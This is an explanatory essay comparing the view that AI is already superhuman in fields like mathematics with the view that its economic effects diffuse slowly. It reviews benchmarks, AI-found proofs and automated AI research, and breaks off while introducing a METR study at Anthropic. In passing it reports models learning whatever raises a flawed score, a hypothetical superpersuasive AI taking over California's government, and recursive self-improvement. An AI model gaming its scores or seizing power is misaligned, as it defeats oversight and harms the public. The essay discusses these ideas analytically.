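# Superintelligence in particular domains versus slow diffusion: which predictions about AI progress deserve trust

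## What the two views claim, and where they differ

By autumn 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperformed nearly everyone at parts of mathematics, programming and computer security, yet jobs, economic growth and daily life had changed far less. People disagree about how to explain this gap. Some hold that AI is already superintelligent in certain fields. Others hold that a new technology changes an economy only as firms and households learn to use it, which took decades with electricity and may take decades again. A third explanation is that AI systems still lack abilities that most jobs need. These views lead to different forecasts for the next few years, though they overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests.

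In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith asked on his blog, Noahpinion, why such capable AI had changed the economy and daily life so little. He writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with a person's range of abilities) or artificial superintelligence (ASI, a system well beyond people) is "certainly here", whichever label one prefers. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, and Terence Tao, whom Smith considers the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. At about the same time, AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography. Yet long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had ten years earlier, productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, and most people still commuted, sat at computers and collected a paycheck.

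### Three explanations of the puzzle

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical regulation, argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that regulation and clinical trials will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She compares medicine with housing, where prices have climbed even though the technology to build better has existed for decades. Clinical trials take around seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. The scientists who saved an infant, "baby KJ", with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone have the science to treat the next child, but still can't do it easily because manufacturing is expensive, partly due to regulation. Teslo also cites Eroom's law, the decades-long fall in new drugs per dollar of research, which happened while scientific tools grew far more powerful. This is weaker evidence than the gene therapy, because running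 out of easy drug targets would cause the same decline even without regulation.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks superintelligence arrived and turned out to be incremental. In his view, people know a sparse set of facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the space between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, that space is smooth and answers are easy to check, so better reasoning helps a great deal. But most of what people care about emerges from complex systems, where a reasoner runs out of facts and can get new ones only through experiment and observation.

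Smith does not settle on one cause. He takes seriously a conjecture by François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, that intelligence is a ratio with an upper bound and that smart people are already fairly close to it. If so, a machine could become smarter than us, but never by as much as we are smarter than dogs. Smith thinks large gains could come anyway, and the rest of his essay, which Asia Times reprinted, describes three routes to them. Builders can create more AI workers by adding data centres, which they cannot do with people. AI could also record and refine the tacit know-how of a firm like Zeiss, whose employees make the world's best mirrors although no one can write down how. And it might exploit regularities in nature or society that are too diffuse for a human mind to hold. All three routes rely on abilities AI has because it is a computer, and none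 requires it to be smarter than a smart person.

These explanations imply different results when someone removes an obstacle. If Teslo is right, a country that speeds up its trials should see more new medicine. She offers China as a natural experiment. A decade ago Chinese biotech firms had no share of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, and now they have more than half. If Sosin is right, the gain from reform is real but limited, because a trial is also a measurement, and nobody can work out its result by reasoning alone. Teslo agrees with much of this. She describes trials as an irreplaceable source of human data, so the bottleneck she emphasises is partly paperwork and partly the time bodies take to respond to drugs.

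### What the terms mean

Domain superintelligence is performance far above the best humans in a bounded field, such as chess or a branch of mathematics, with no claim about other fields. "ASI in domains" is shorthand for the view that AI has reached that level in some fields. The label covers several related claims and isn't the name of an established school. Sosin and Smith both hold versions of the view, and Smith's is broader than most. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, from early 2026, he argues that language models have roughly human-level skill with words, concepts and patterns, and that no person can match this skill combined with a computer's speed and memory. For example, a model can read an entire scientific literature in minutes.

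*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reserves "ASI" for general superintelligence, meaning a system with superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. It excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Its informal bar is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Smith uses a far less demanding definition in saying that ASI is "certainly here", and many disputes over whether ASI has arrived stem from this difference in definitions.

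The slow-diffusion view is that AI's economic and social effects will take years or decades to arrive, because adoption and reorganisation limit their speed. Its proponents distinguish capability, which is what a system can do under test conditions, from diffusion, which is how widely and deeply firms and households use a technology, and what they change to exploit it. The best-known statement of the view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argued in 2025 that even a system everyone agreed to call AGI would not shock the economy, because businesses would still have to build products, train workers and reorganise, and governments would still have to settle the rules. The word "normal" is misleading here, since Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in his July 2026 conference keynote,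 *What will be left for us to work on?*

On the missing-capability reading, AI's effects are small because the systems still lack abilities that most jobs require. The usual example is learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the reading's most prominent advocate, argues that firms would quickly adopt AI that was truly equivalent to a human employee, so people who blame slow diffusion are excusing a gap in the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They noted in 2025 that a much-improved version of o3, then OpenAI's newest model, would still be unable to learn new skills from experience without further training. But they expect adjustment to take decades even if someone fixed that, whereas Patel expects rapid adoption.

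### Height, breadth and speed

People who argue about whether AI "is superintelligent" are often answering different questions: how far AI surpasses humans in its best fields, how many fields it surpasses them in, and how fast its use spreads. Someone can answer one of these confidently without settling the other two.

The question of height depends largely on what "above" means. A system may solve problems that defeat every human, or solve ordinary problems faster and in greater number. Smith's early-2026 evidence was mostly of the latter kind. By then, AI tools had helped get about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked as solved, mostly through literature search. In only a couple of cases had a model produced an original proof with little human input. Tao described the machines as working through a long tail of obscure problems and solving the easiest. The Jacobian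 conjecture is different because able people had tried it for generations. The mathematical case for domain superintelligence became much stronger between Smith's two essays.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that many fields leave so much room for improvement on human performance. In a passage Smith quotes, they say that few real-world mental tasks resemble chess, where human limits are so severe that a machine can far outperform people. Many other tasks have a high irreducible error, which remains however good the reasoner is, because the outcome is partly random or the data are missing. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is badly wrong. *The Three AI Pills*, which he published in August 2026, calls the belief that minds top out near the level of a smart human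 "Intelligence Denialism". It argues that a machine with all human abilities combined, running faster, cheaper and in parallel, would outclass everyone even if no single ability improved. This argument counts less against Smith than against others, because Smith's own case rests on much the same combination. It also doesn't answer the prediction about elections, because running many fast forecasters doesn't supply information that all of them lack.

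The number of fields is harder to state because ability is so uneven. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, after a phrase of Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* gives two examples: AI systems answered five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a few months later leading chatbots advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he needed to take his car there. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Mowshowitz expects AI to become superhuman at approximately everything within the lifetimes of people now living.

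The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI industry that excelled mostly at mathematics and coding would have huge social effects in the near term, even if its progress in those two fields were accelerating, which he also doubts. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and sells mathematical consulting to the world. It would stay poor, he argues, because world demand for such consulting is small and mathematical skill helps too little in other trades. His argument does not depend on slow diffusion, since the total gain would be modest even if every customer adopted the mathematical consultant tomorrow. The analogy fits coding less well, because so many industries run on software.

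The two views differ most on speed. Narayanan traces four stages from new methods to economic effect. He claims that the last and slowest, the reorganisation of work, takes decades and had not really started by July 2026, even in software. He says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its outlook on this possibility. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, automated AI research leads to superintelligence within about a year. A reader commenting on the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor said the disagreement was over whether successive gains shrink, as when each generation of runners takes fewer seconds off the mile than the last, or whether each gain makes the next one larger.

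A separate dispute, which may be the deepest, is whether these obstacles would slow a sufficiently capable AI. Mowshowitz claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually disagreements about future capabilities. If so, slow diffusion is hardly an independent position, since a capable enough AI would find its own way around the obstacles. He reports an exchange about whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion in under ten years, with existing construction methods. The policy writer Dean Ball said no. Mowshowitz said yes, if the AI were persuasive enough, though it would take over the government of California in the process. Teslo met the same argument at a dinner, where she raised her worries about trial regulation and an employee of an AI laboratory replied that AI would soon be hyperpersuasive.

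Nobody has evidence about machines of that kind, so we can learn little from the railway exchange about the next few years. The AI systems of 2026 do not remove the constraints of planning law, so it is reasonable to treat friction and capability as separate quantities when forecasting that period. It is much less clear that this is reasonable for forecasts about 2040.

### What each view predicts

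Some people hold both views, which are compatible because a machine can be brilliant at proofs while a university still takes three years to change its syllabus. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the economist Tyler Cowen judged o3 to be AGI on the principle that he knew it when he saw it. Yet his *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* argues that AI will change the economy slowly. Sectors whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time, a pattern economists call cost disease, and he expects many of them to adopt AI late or use it badly because they are governmental or subsidised. He suggested that a doubter from the AI world sit in on a Faculty Senate meeting.

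The two views conflict only when their supporters predict visible effects. If AI is superintelligent in a field, and if that matters, the field should soon change a lot, with more theorems, cheaper software, and more security holes found and fixed. Gross domestic product need not change. Smith forecast roughly this in early 2026. He conceded that it was not yet clear whether AI was speeding up science, since publications had risen sharply but much of the new material looked poor. He expected the answer to be clear within a few years at most.

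People who hold the slow-diffusion view expect delay even in the fields where AI is strongest. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies were shipping software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remained unclear. He predicts no discontinuity even if AI performs every definable task in most cognitive jobs, because people will still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and cannot be skipped.

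Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, amounting to half of economic inputs, total output would rise by 19 per cent, or about 0.9 per cent a year over twenty years. The calculation limits the size of the effect more than its speed, because the tasks AI cannot do would limit the gains from the rest however quickly everyone adopted it. A decade of ordinary growth would therefore be as consistent with Jones's argument as with Narayanan's, and could not by itself show that slow diffusion was the cause.

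If AI's effects are small because it lacks a necessary capability, they will stay small until developers supply it, whatever managers do, and then they will come quickly.

Mathematics is a poor test of which forecast is right. A proof is complete once someone has checked it, so there is hardly any delay between the capability and its effect, and another solved conjecture is not evidence against slow diffusion. Software is a better test because the models are strong there and firms adopted them early, yet code still has to pass through reviewers, products and customers before anyone benefits. Hanson proposes measuring the number of programmers multiplied by their wages, which should have risen noticeably if AI had substantially raised their productivity. He finds that it has not. His inference holds only if demand for software grows more than in proportion as software gets cheaper. If demand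 grows less than that, total wages could fall even as every programmer became twice as productive.

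## How AI becomes superhuman in some fields, and how that is measured

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. A proof checker can verify a proof written in a formal language, and automated tests can check a program. Researchers call such a field a verifiable domain. Easy checking helps developers train a model, and later helps users pick one good answer out of thousands of bad ones.

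### Training against automatic checkers

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, which gives it a rough ability to imitate their reasoning. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts each problem several times, perhaps sixteen, and a program gives a score of 1 to each attempt that reaches the right answer and 0 to the others. Training then makes the model more likely to write the successful attempts and less likely to write the failures. Developers can repeat this over huge numbers of problems without anyone reading the attempts.

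In a common version of the method, the model learns from how far each score lies from the group's average. If two of sixteen attempts pass, the average is 1/8, so each success scores 7/8 above it and each failure 1/8 below. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. When an attempt passes with probability p, the scores have a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. A model therefore learns most from problems it solves some of the time, and developers need harder problems as it improves. Mathematics can supply plenty of these, since software can generate unlimited theorems with correct proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, as Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*.

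The checker is also useful after training, when it can pick out a correct answer from many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. Real attempts are less independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller, and more attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero. The gain also depends on recognising the successful attempt. Without a checker, someone with a hundred legal arguments may be unable to find the one that is excellent.

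Feedback is much slower in the physical world. In their 2025 essay for Knight Columbia, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, better performance produced better data, which improved performance again. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for cars, because errors on the road are dangerous and companies could expand testing only gradually.

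AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to that essay, objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because their software learned too little from each hour of driving, and that future systems may learn more. This is a good answer for driving, since people can learn it with little experience, but a weaker one for drug trials, where even a fast learner has to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

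In other fields people disagree about what a good answer is. In law, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, a computer can easily score a program that sorts legal requests by subject, but lawyers reasonably disagree about the best strategy for a court filing. A score can also be wrong. Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly predicted sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Training against a bad score makes such problems worse, because a model learns whatever raises the score.

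Belova and colleagues offer a different explanation of why mathematics and programming lead. They claim that language models reason deeply only in these fields because both already have rigorous abstractions, such as formal logic and programming languages, from which a model can build new solutions. They propose writing down similar structures for medicine, law and other fields, then training small specialist models on them to reach what they call domain-specific superintelligence. The two explanations are hard to separate because a formal language provides both the abstractions and the checker, but they lead to different advice. A careful map of medical concepts could produce a superhuman diagnostician if abstractions are enough. If progress depends mostly on the checker, the map will help much less until someone can also tell quickly which diagnoses were right.

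### The mathematical results

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, it had 50 problems and the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Errors in the original problems explain little of the rise. Epoch had dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, and the 2025 model got no credit for any faulty problem, it would still have scored only about 9 per cent on the sound ones.

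AI does far worse on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch also assembled 68 open problems left by Paul Erdős, and AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. Yet in July 2026 Smith wrote on Noahpinion that solving Erdős problems had become "almost child's play" for the best models. The claims differ partly because people announce successes and rarely announce failures, whereas results on a fixed set of problems include both. Two out of 68 is not a poor result by human standards, because mathematicians had already failed on all 68. Nobody knows how many a strong human team would solve on the same budget.

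The Jacobian conjecture shows why some famous problems suit machines. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. One map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it. Such a map may be enormously hard to find, but anyone can check it with a computer using routine algebra.

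The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. According to IBTimes' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first set nearly 100 AI agents to work on a related problem for about 50 hours, then set roughly 10,000 to work on Navier–Stokes. After 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), these agents had a long proof, which another model translated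 into Lean in 17 hours.

Mathematicians believe the September proof is technically correct but find its 166 dense pages hard to learn from, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). It also left open a version of the problem that many of them care about more, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to settle that version in a 79-page paper on 20 November, with AI helping throughout. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) explains that their argument depends on a numerical calculation they had not released. In late November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

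On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. Their positions determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof that malicious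 code in the original could not affect.

All these precautions were necessary because "checked in Lean" can mean much less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the two-line version fails when a, b and c are all zero. A person has to catch such mistakes, even when a statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. OpenAI's Lean code for Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960,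 proves only a corollary. A sign error has already invalidated three of the papers without Lean code.

The Riemann proof passed much stricter checks than most of that release, and its correctness is no longer in serious doubt. But the Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In December the institute had still not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

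### How a headline score can mislead

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Both came from the same model, running in different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and decides which information the model can still see as a task gets longer. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory.

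Both scores are accurate, but they have different uses. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, including with the best score of 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March. The tailored harness better shows what a company could get from Astra after fitting software around it. Comparing March's 0.5 per cent with September's 99.9 per cent would credit the model with progress that partly came from the harness. A reader given only the 62.7 per cent figure might conclude that Astra lacked an ability, when it fell short mostly because it had no good way of keeping notes.

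The standard score also illustrates jaggedness. The model that solved nearly every Tier 4 problem, which most mathematicians could not attempt, did worse on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. This makes it risky to infer general ability from any one score, however high. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, where language models are strongest, rather than the skills a lawyer uses with clients and in court. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work.

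Developers also prepare their models for the tests. In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert explains that AI companies pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. A rising score may therefore reflect a company's decision to work on one kind of problem, and be weak evidence of progress on others. This somewhat weakens the FrontierMath result but hardly affects the Riemann proof, since nobody could buy training data containing the answer.

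Lambert also saw "no signs" in 2025 that language models were becoming superhuman in the way that AlphaGo had. He observed that the systems furthest ahead of people had trained in closed worlds such as Go, where the rules define everything, unlike in software engineering or AI research. His doubt now looks wrong for mathematics, but his reasoning has held up better, because Lean turns proving a theorem into something like a game with complete rules.

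Computer security is partly a closed world too, since an attack either succeeds or fails. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of how dangerous the model could be, not a direct comparison with the best human hackers.

### Superintelligence or persistence at scale

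A claim that an AI is superintelligent in a domain needs a comparison with humans, and FrontierMath provides a limited one. Mathematicians wrote its problems and know the answers, so a model with a near-perfect score performs as well as a group of specialists, each working in their own speciality. No single person could match that range, and the model is much faster. But the test cannot show that the model can solve problems these specialists can't, because it includes no such problems.

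The Navier–Stokes proof goes beyond what people had managed, but it took 10,000 agents 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work by one agent. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI took the same broad approach as Buckmaster and Alpöge, which Buckmaster says "almost nobody" else was working on. OpenAI had started after hearing rumours of their progress. Mathematicians had also sensed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The result looks more like persistence at scale than insight no human could have had. That persistence is still very valuable, because a large group of people could not have read one another's work fast enough to finish in four days.

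The Riemann proof is stronger evidence. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. In a note quoted by Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he says Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not yet expert in those parts of the argument. The model made advances on the most famous open problem in mathematics that a leading mathematician working with it could not fully follow.

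Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and showed to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, one person reached the same result at about the same time, which would put AI level with the best living mathematicians rather than far above them. If it fails, the case for domain superintelligence in number theory becomes considerably stronger.

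For now, AI with a large budget can reasonably be called superhuman at proving precisely stated theorems in some branches of mathematics, mainly because it works fast and can keep going for a long time. There is no comparable evidence that it is superhuman at choosing which questions to ask or explaining why a result is true. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, told NPR that it had been "very difficult" to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof. This is unsurprising given how developers train these models, since a proof checker gives the same score to a proof that explains everything and to one that nobody can read.

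### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor think few fields resemble chess. They attribute the machines' lead in chess to human slowness, and argue that speed matters little in most real-world tasks. They also argue that AI should be measured against a person using AI, since people have always extended their abilities with tools. In chess, that person adds nothing and does best to defer to the program. In Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, the person chose the direction, so by this standard the work is a success for a human with a tool. That description fits OpenAI's swarm of agents much less well.

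They add that in many other fields human performance is already close to the irreducible error. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability it gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives the candidate a probability p will score, on average, 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². A perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent and still average 0.21, which is the irreducible error. Someone who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. If human teams are typically this close, even a perfect machine can beat them by only 0.01 on average.

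AI Futures accepts that such floors exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. There is no single human level, because the best person in a city usually beats the best in a village, and better methods keep raising the record. AI Futures gives the example of forecasting, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study in the 1980s. He identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later methods for combining many forecasts beat individuals. Someone writing in 1980 might have taken the professional pundit as the limit. Evolution gives no reason to expect a limit at our level either, since it did not select people for accurate probability forecasts.

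The election example can illustrate AI Futures' point. The races everyone rates at 70 per cent might really be of two kinds, half with a 90 per cent chance and half with a 50 per cent chance. A better reasoner who could tell them apart from published polls would have an average error floor of 0.17 instead of 0.21. So an error that one forecaster cannot reduce may be reducible for another who gets more out of the same data. The size of the gap is an empirical question, and AI Futures concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example in which the room for improvement may be small.

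Smith adds that more data may not help much, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error about the future. Each further day of accurate prediction requires far more precise measurement, until the precision needed becomes impractical for any reasoner.

Chollet's argument is about learning rather than prediction. The ratio he considers bounded is roughly how much skill a system gains from its experience. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, because polishing a nearly round ball changes little. He does not place people exactly at the bound. He also expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, though he thinks people can get much of this from external tools. His view is compatible with the Navier–Stokes result, because ten thousand agents that each learn no better than a clever person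 could still prove a theorem that no person had proved.

AI Futures replies that people differ in how efficiently they learn "by orders of magnitude", which would be odd if our species were close to a limit. But some of this difference must come from what people already know. A physicist can learn a new theory from a short hint because of years of earlier study, and someone who needs a full course may be no worse at learning. The differences between people therefore make it less likely that learning efficiency is capped at the human level, but they don't rule it out.

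The ceiling argument fails for fields like chess, formal proof and much of programming, because nothing in them is random, the relevant facts are all available, and a machine can keep searching long after a person would stop. The argument is much more convincing for elections and other events that depend on chance or on facts nobody has, where we should expect any lead a machine has to be small. In matters of taste, it is hard to say what vastly superhuman performance would be. Smith remarks that Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics and merely sensible when he talks about where to have lunch.

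Medicine and much of business lie in between. Some of a doctor's mistakes are errors of reasoning, which a better reasoner could avoid today, and others happen because nobody has measured the relevant facts. There is no reason to expect AI's reasoning to stop improving at the level of the best doctors, but mistakes caused by missing facts will decline only as fast as people run tests and trials.

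## Whether strength in a few fields spreads to the rest

Most people don't work in mathematics, programming or computer security, so AI's wider effects depend on whether its strength in those fields spreads to other kinds of work. It could spread directly, if a model that learns to prove theorems also gets better at law or management. It could also spread through AI research, because a model that was superhuman at improving AI might develop the abilities that didn't transfer directly.

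### How many dimensions intelligence has

In November 2026, Robin Hanson asked on Overcoming Bias whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or a great many particular ones. His imaginary nation of mathematical consultants was part of this larger question. He remembers the question from 1984, when he first studied AI, and it later became one of his main disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

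In a simple model, performance at task i is aᵢg + sᵢ, where g is an ability that all tasks share, aᵢ is how much the task depends on it, and sᵢ is skill that helps only with that task. Training that raises g improves performance on every task, but training that raises only the s for mathematics doesn't improve performance on any other.

People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well, and Hanson agrees that a country might do well by giving its best mathematics students its most important jobs. But this only means that mathematics is a good way to find people with high general intelligence (g), not that studying it raises g. Hanson bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same inherited library of particular skills faster and more reliably. If he is right, a bigger or faster model should improve at everything it can already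 do, but extra training in mathematics would hardly help it learn to run a warehouse.

The best evidence for transfer comes from text prediction, the first stage of training. Developers who made their models larger used to get many new abilities at once without aiming for any of them. But the training text covered almost every subject, so this is evidence that broad training produces broad ability, not that narrow training does.

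In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that reinforcement learning spreads ability in the same way. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI models, which says one engineer spends a week on each task to fix one failure. Such piecemeal work would be needed much less if skills transferred freely. Reed also thinks AI companies would have demonstrated broad transfer by now if they could. Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly questioned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about this in an interview, and Reed heard only loose analogies with the text-prediction models of several years earlier.

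Reed wrote in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Its score could mean that models are getting better at learning unfamiliar things in general, or that companies trained them on similar puzzles, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The evidence for direct transfer is therefore thin, but Hanson's view that there is little direct transfer also rests on a bet about brains rather than an experiment with machines.

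### From AI research to everything else

Patel thinks today's AI systems lack something most jobs need, but he expects automated AI researchers to supply it soon, even if skills don't transfer directly. Noah Smith quotes the argument on Noahpinion.

Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by autumn 2026 AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel claims that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever people can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. His examples are programming contests and well-defined open problems in mathematics. The record in mathematics supports his claim fairly well, at least for precisely stated theorems.

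Patel then argues that AI research is the same kind of work, because much of it is finding fairly easy improvements through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, both of which suit current models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, adds that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours. Models can already do many tasks of that length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had reached about 12 hours by early 2026.

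The comparison with mathematics is weakened, though, by the fact that AI research has no equivalent of Lean. The only sure way to find out whether a new training method works in a very large model is to train one, which is slow and expensive. Researchers try ideas on small models first, but the results don't always hold at full size. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whose September guest post Smith also summarises, points out that in OpenAI's own data AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process.

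Patel says that today's models already work about ten times as fast as people, and that automated researchers would also work nights and weekends, so each would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. This is about right, since working at ten times human speed for 168 hours a week gives 42 times the output of a 40-hour week.

Fifty times the labour would speed up progress by less than fifty times, however, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the rate of progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. In that model, fifty times the labour on the same computers would make algorithms improve about seven times as fast, which is still a huge change. Forethought's *Will AI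 R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These researchers could keep improving the software on existing chips, without waiting for new factories.

Patel expects strength in AI research to spread to other fields because automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, than exist today. This would remove the labour shortage implied by Mechanize's figure of a week per task. But an engineer who builds a practice task for managing a company has to decide what counts as managing it well, and working 50 times faster doesn't settle that. The spread to other fields depends on this step, which is the least certain part of Patel's argument.

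### The evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported on whether AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and surveys of Anthropic employees. They also conducted about 15 interviews.

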